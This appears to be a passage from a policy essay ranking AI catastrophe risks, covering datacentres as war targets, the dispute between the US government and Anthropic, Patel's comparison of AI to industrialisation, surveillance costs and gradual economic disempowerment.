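Dependence on AI also creates targets. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic's prospectus named the company's reliance on Taiwanese chips as a serious vulnerability. Once businesses, hospitals and armies rely on the same datacentres, an attack meant to weaken an army would also stop hospitals and payrolls.

Electricity shows how this can happen. In 1991 the American-led coalition bombed Iraq's power stations, partly to disrupt its military command, and the water pumps and sewage plants stopped as well. The demographer Beth Daponte estimated that the war directly killed about 3,500 civilians and that about 111,000 people died from the ill health that followed, though sanctions and a civil uprising also contributed. Under the definitions used here, such deaths would count under state war if an attack with AI caused them. They would raise the death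 toll of a war even if no more missiles were fired. They would also make sabotage of datacentres, which some strategists regard as a mild alternative to war, more harmful.

### Is AI more like a factory than a weapon?

Early in 2026, the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Ben Thompson argued that if a private company had built nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have had every reason to destroy that company.

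Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), rejects the comparison. A nuclear bomb does one thing, he writes, while AI is "closer to the process of industrialization itself". Applied to the industrial revolution, Thompson's reasoning would have let governments seize any factory and ruin any manufacturer who refused to cooperate. Industry also produced bombers and poison gas, but free societies restricted those weapons and left most factories alone. Patel wants governments to likewise ban destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and to pass laws against their own abuses. He also points out that the Department of War could have hired one of Anthropic's competitors.

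He mainly fears governments. He estimates that having AI watch every surveillance camera in America would cost about $30 billion a year. He assumes 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process data) per frame and a price of 10 cents per million tokens, and the arithmetic is right. If the price fell tenfold each year, as he expects, the same surveillance would cost $300 million two years later. He thinks a licensing system for AI would give governments a tool for controlling everything else.

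The industrial comparison, however, gives little reason to worry less about war. Industrialisation produced weapons that killed roughly 80 million people in two world wars, and it made the European conquests possible. Governments banned the use of poison gas in 1925, but Iraq used it in the 1980s. Laws against particular uses work reasonably well on companies and citizens because courts can punish them, but nobody can reliably punish the great powers, which are the users in state war. If AI resembles industrialisation, Patel may be right about how to regulate companies, but war between states could still be the greatest danger.

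Patel concedes that his argument depends on several companies staying close to the frontier. If one of them gained an insurmountable lead and could build robot armies, he agrees that it should not remain in private hands, although he doubts that a government would be a safer owner. The lag of only a few months between closed and open models supports his expectation that companies will stay close, but the concentration of computing power and the possibility that AI will improve itself count against it.

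One compromise is to remove only the abilities most specific to weapons. In an interview with the journalist Derek Thompson, a representative of Anthropic said that companies should work with governments to remove abilities such as helping to make nuclear or biological weapons. That could work for biological weapons, because few customers need to know how to make a disease more contagious. It would do little to limit military planning or drone control, which draw on the same skills as running a delivery company.

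### Harms without an attack

A ranking based on weapons covers events such as a war, an explosion or an attack, but some harms AI could do through the economy would not be distinct events. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war, because its damage spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. The paper's examples are disinformation, polarisation and faked media. The comparison is loose, because nuclear winter needs a war to start it and these harms need no such trigger.

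Industrialisation did damage slowly. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by about 12 per cent. Wages later caught up, partly because employers still needed workers, who could strike and eventually vote. Anthropic told investors to expect economic disruption "greater in magnitude" than earlier technologies caused, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

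With obedient AI, employers and governments might stop needing most people. Suppose an economy triples in size while workers' share of income falls from 60 to 20 per cent. Total wages stay the same, but employers depend on workers much less. A strike would do them little harm, and a government that taxed a few AI companies would have less reason to care what everyone else wanted. In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called this the "intelligence curse", by analogy with oil states, whose rulers can live off exports without their citizens' cooperation. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions in this way even if no AI tried to seize power.

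Oil states are suggestive evidence at best. Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. People who could still vote might also tax the owners of AI and share the proceeds. This loss of bargaining power does not fit any of the five categories of catastrophe. Domination by one controller comes closest, because people without bargaining power are easier to dominate, but they could lose it without anyone trying to dominate them.

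Adding this slow harm to the ranking requires a way to compare a worse life with a death. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that 4 billion people each lose a tenth of their quality of life for ten years. The expected loss is 400 million years of good life. Suppose also that each death in a nuclear war takes 40 years of life. The median expert's 5 per cent chance of such a war then gives an expected loss of 20 million years if the war kills 10 million people, and 720 million years if it kills 360 million. The slow harm therefore ranks above war at the lower death toll and below it at the higher one. The ranking also depends on the figure of one tenth, which people could dispute even if they agreed on every fact about the economy.
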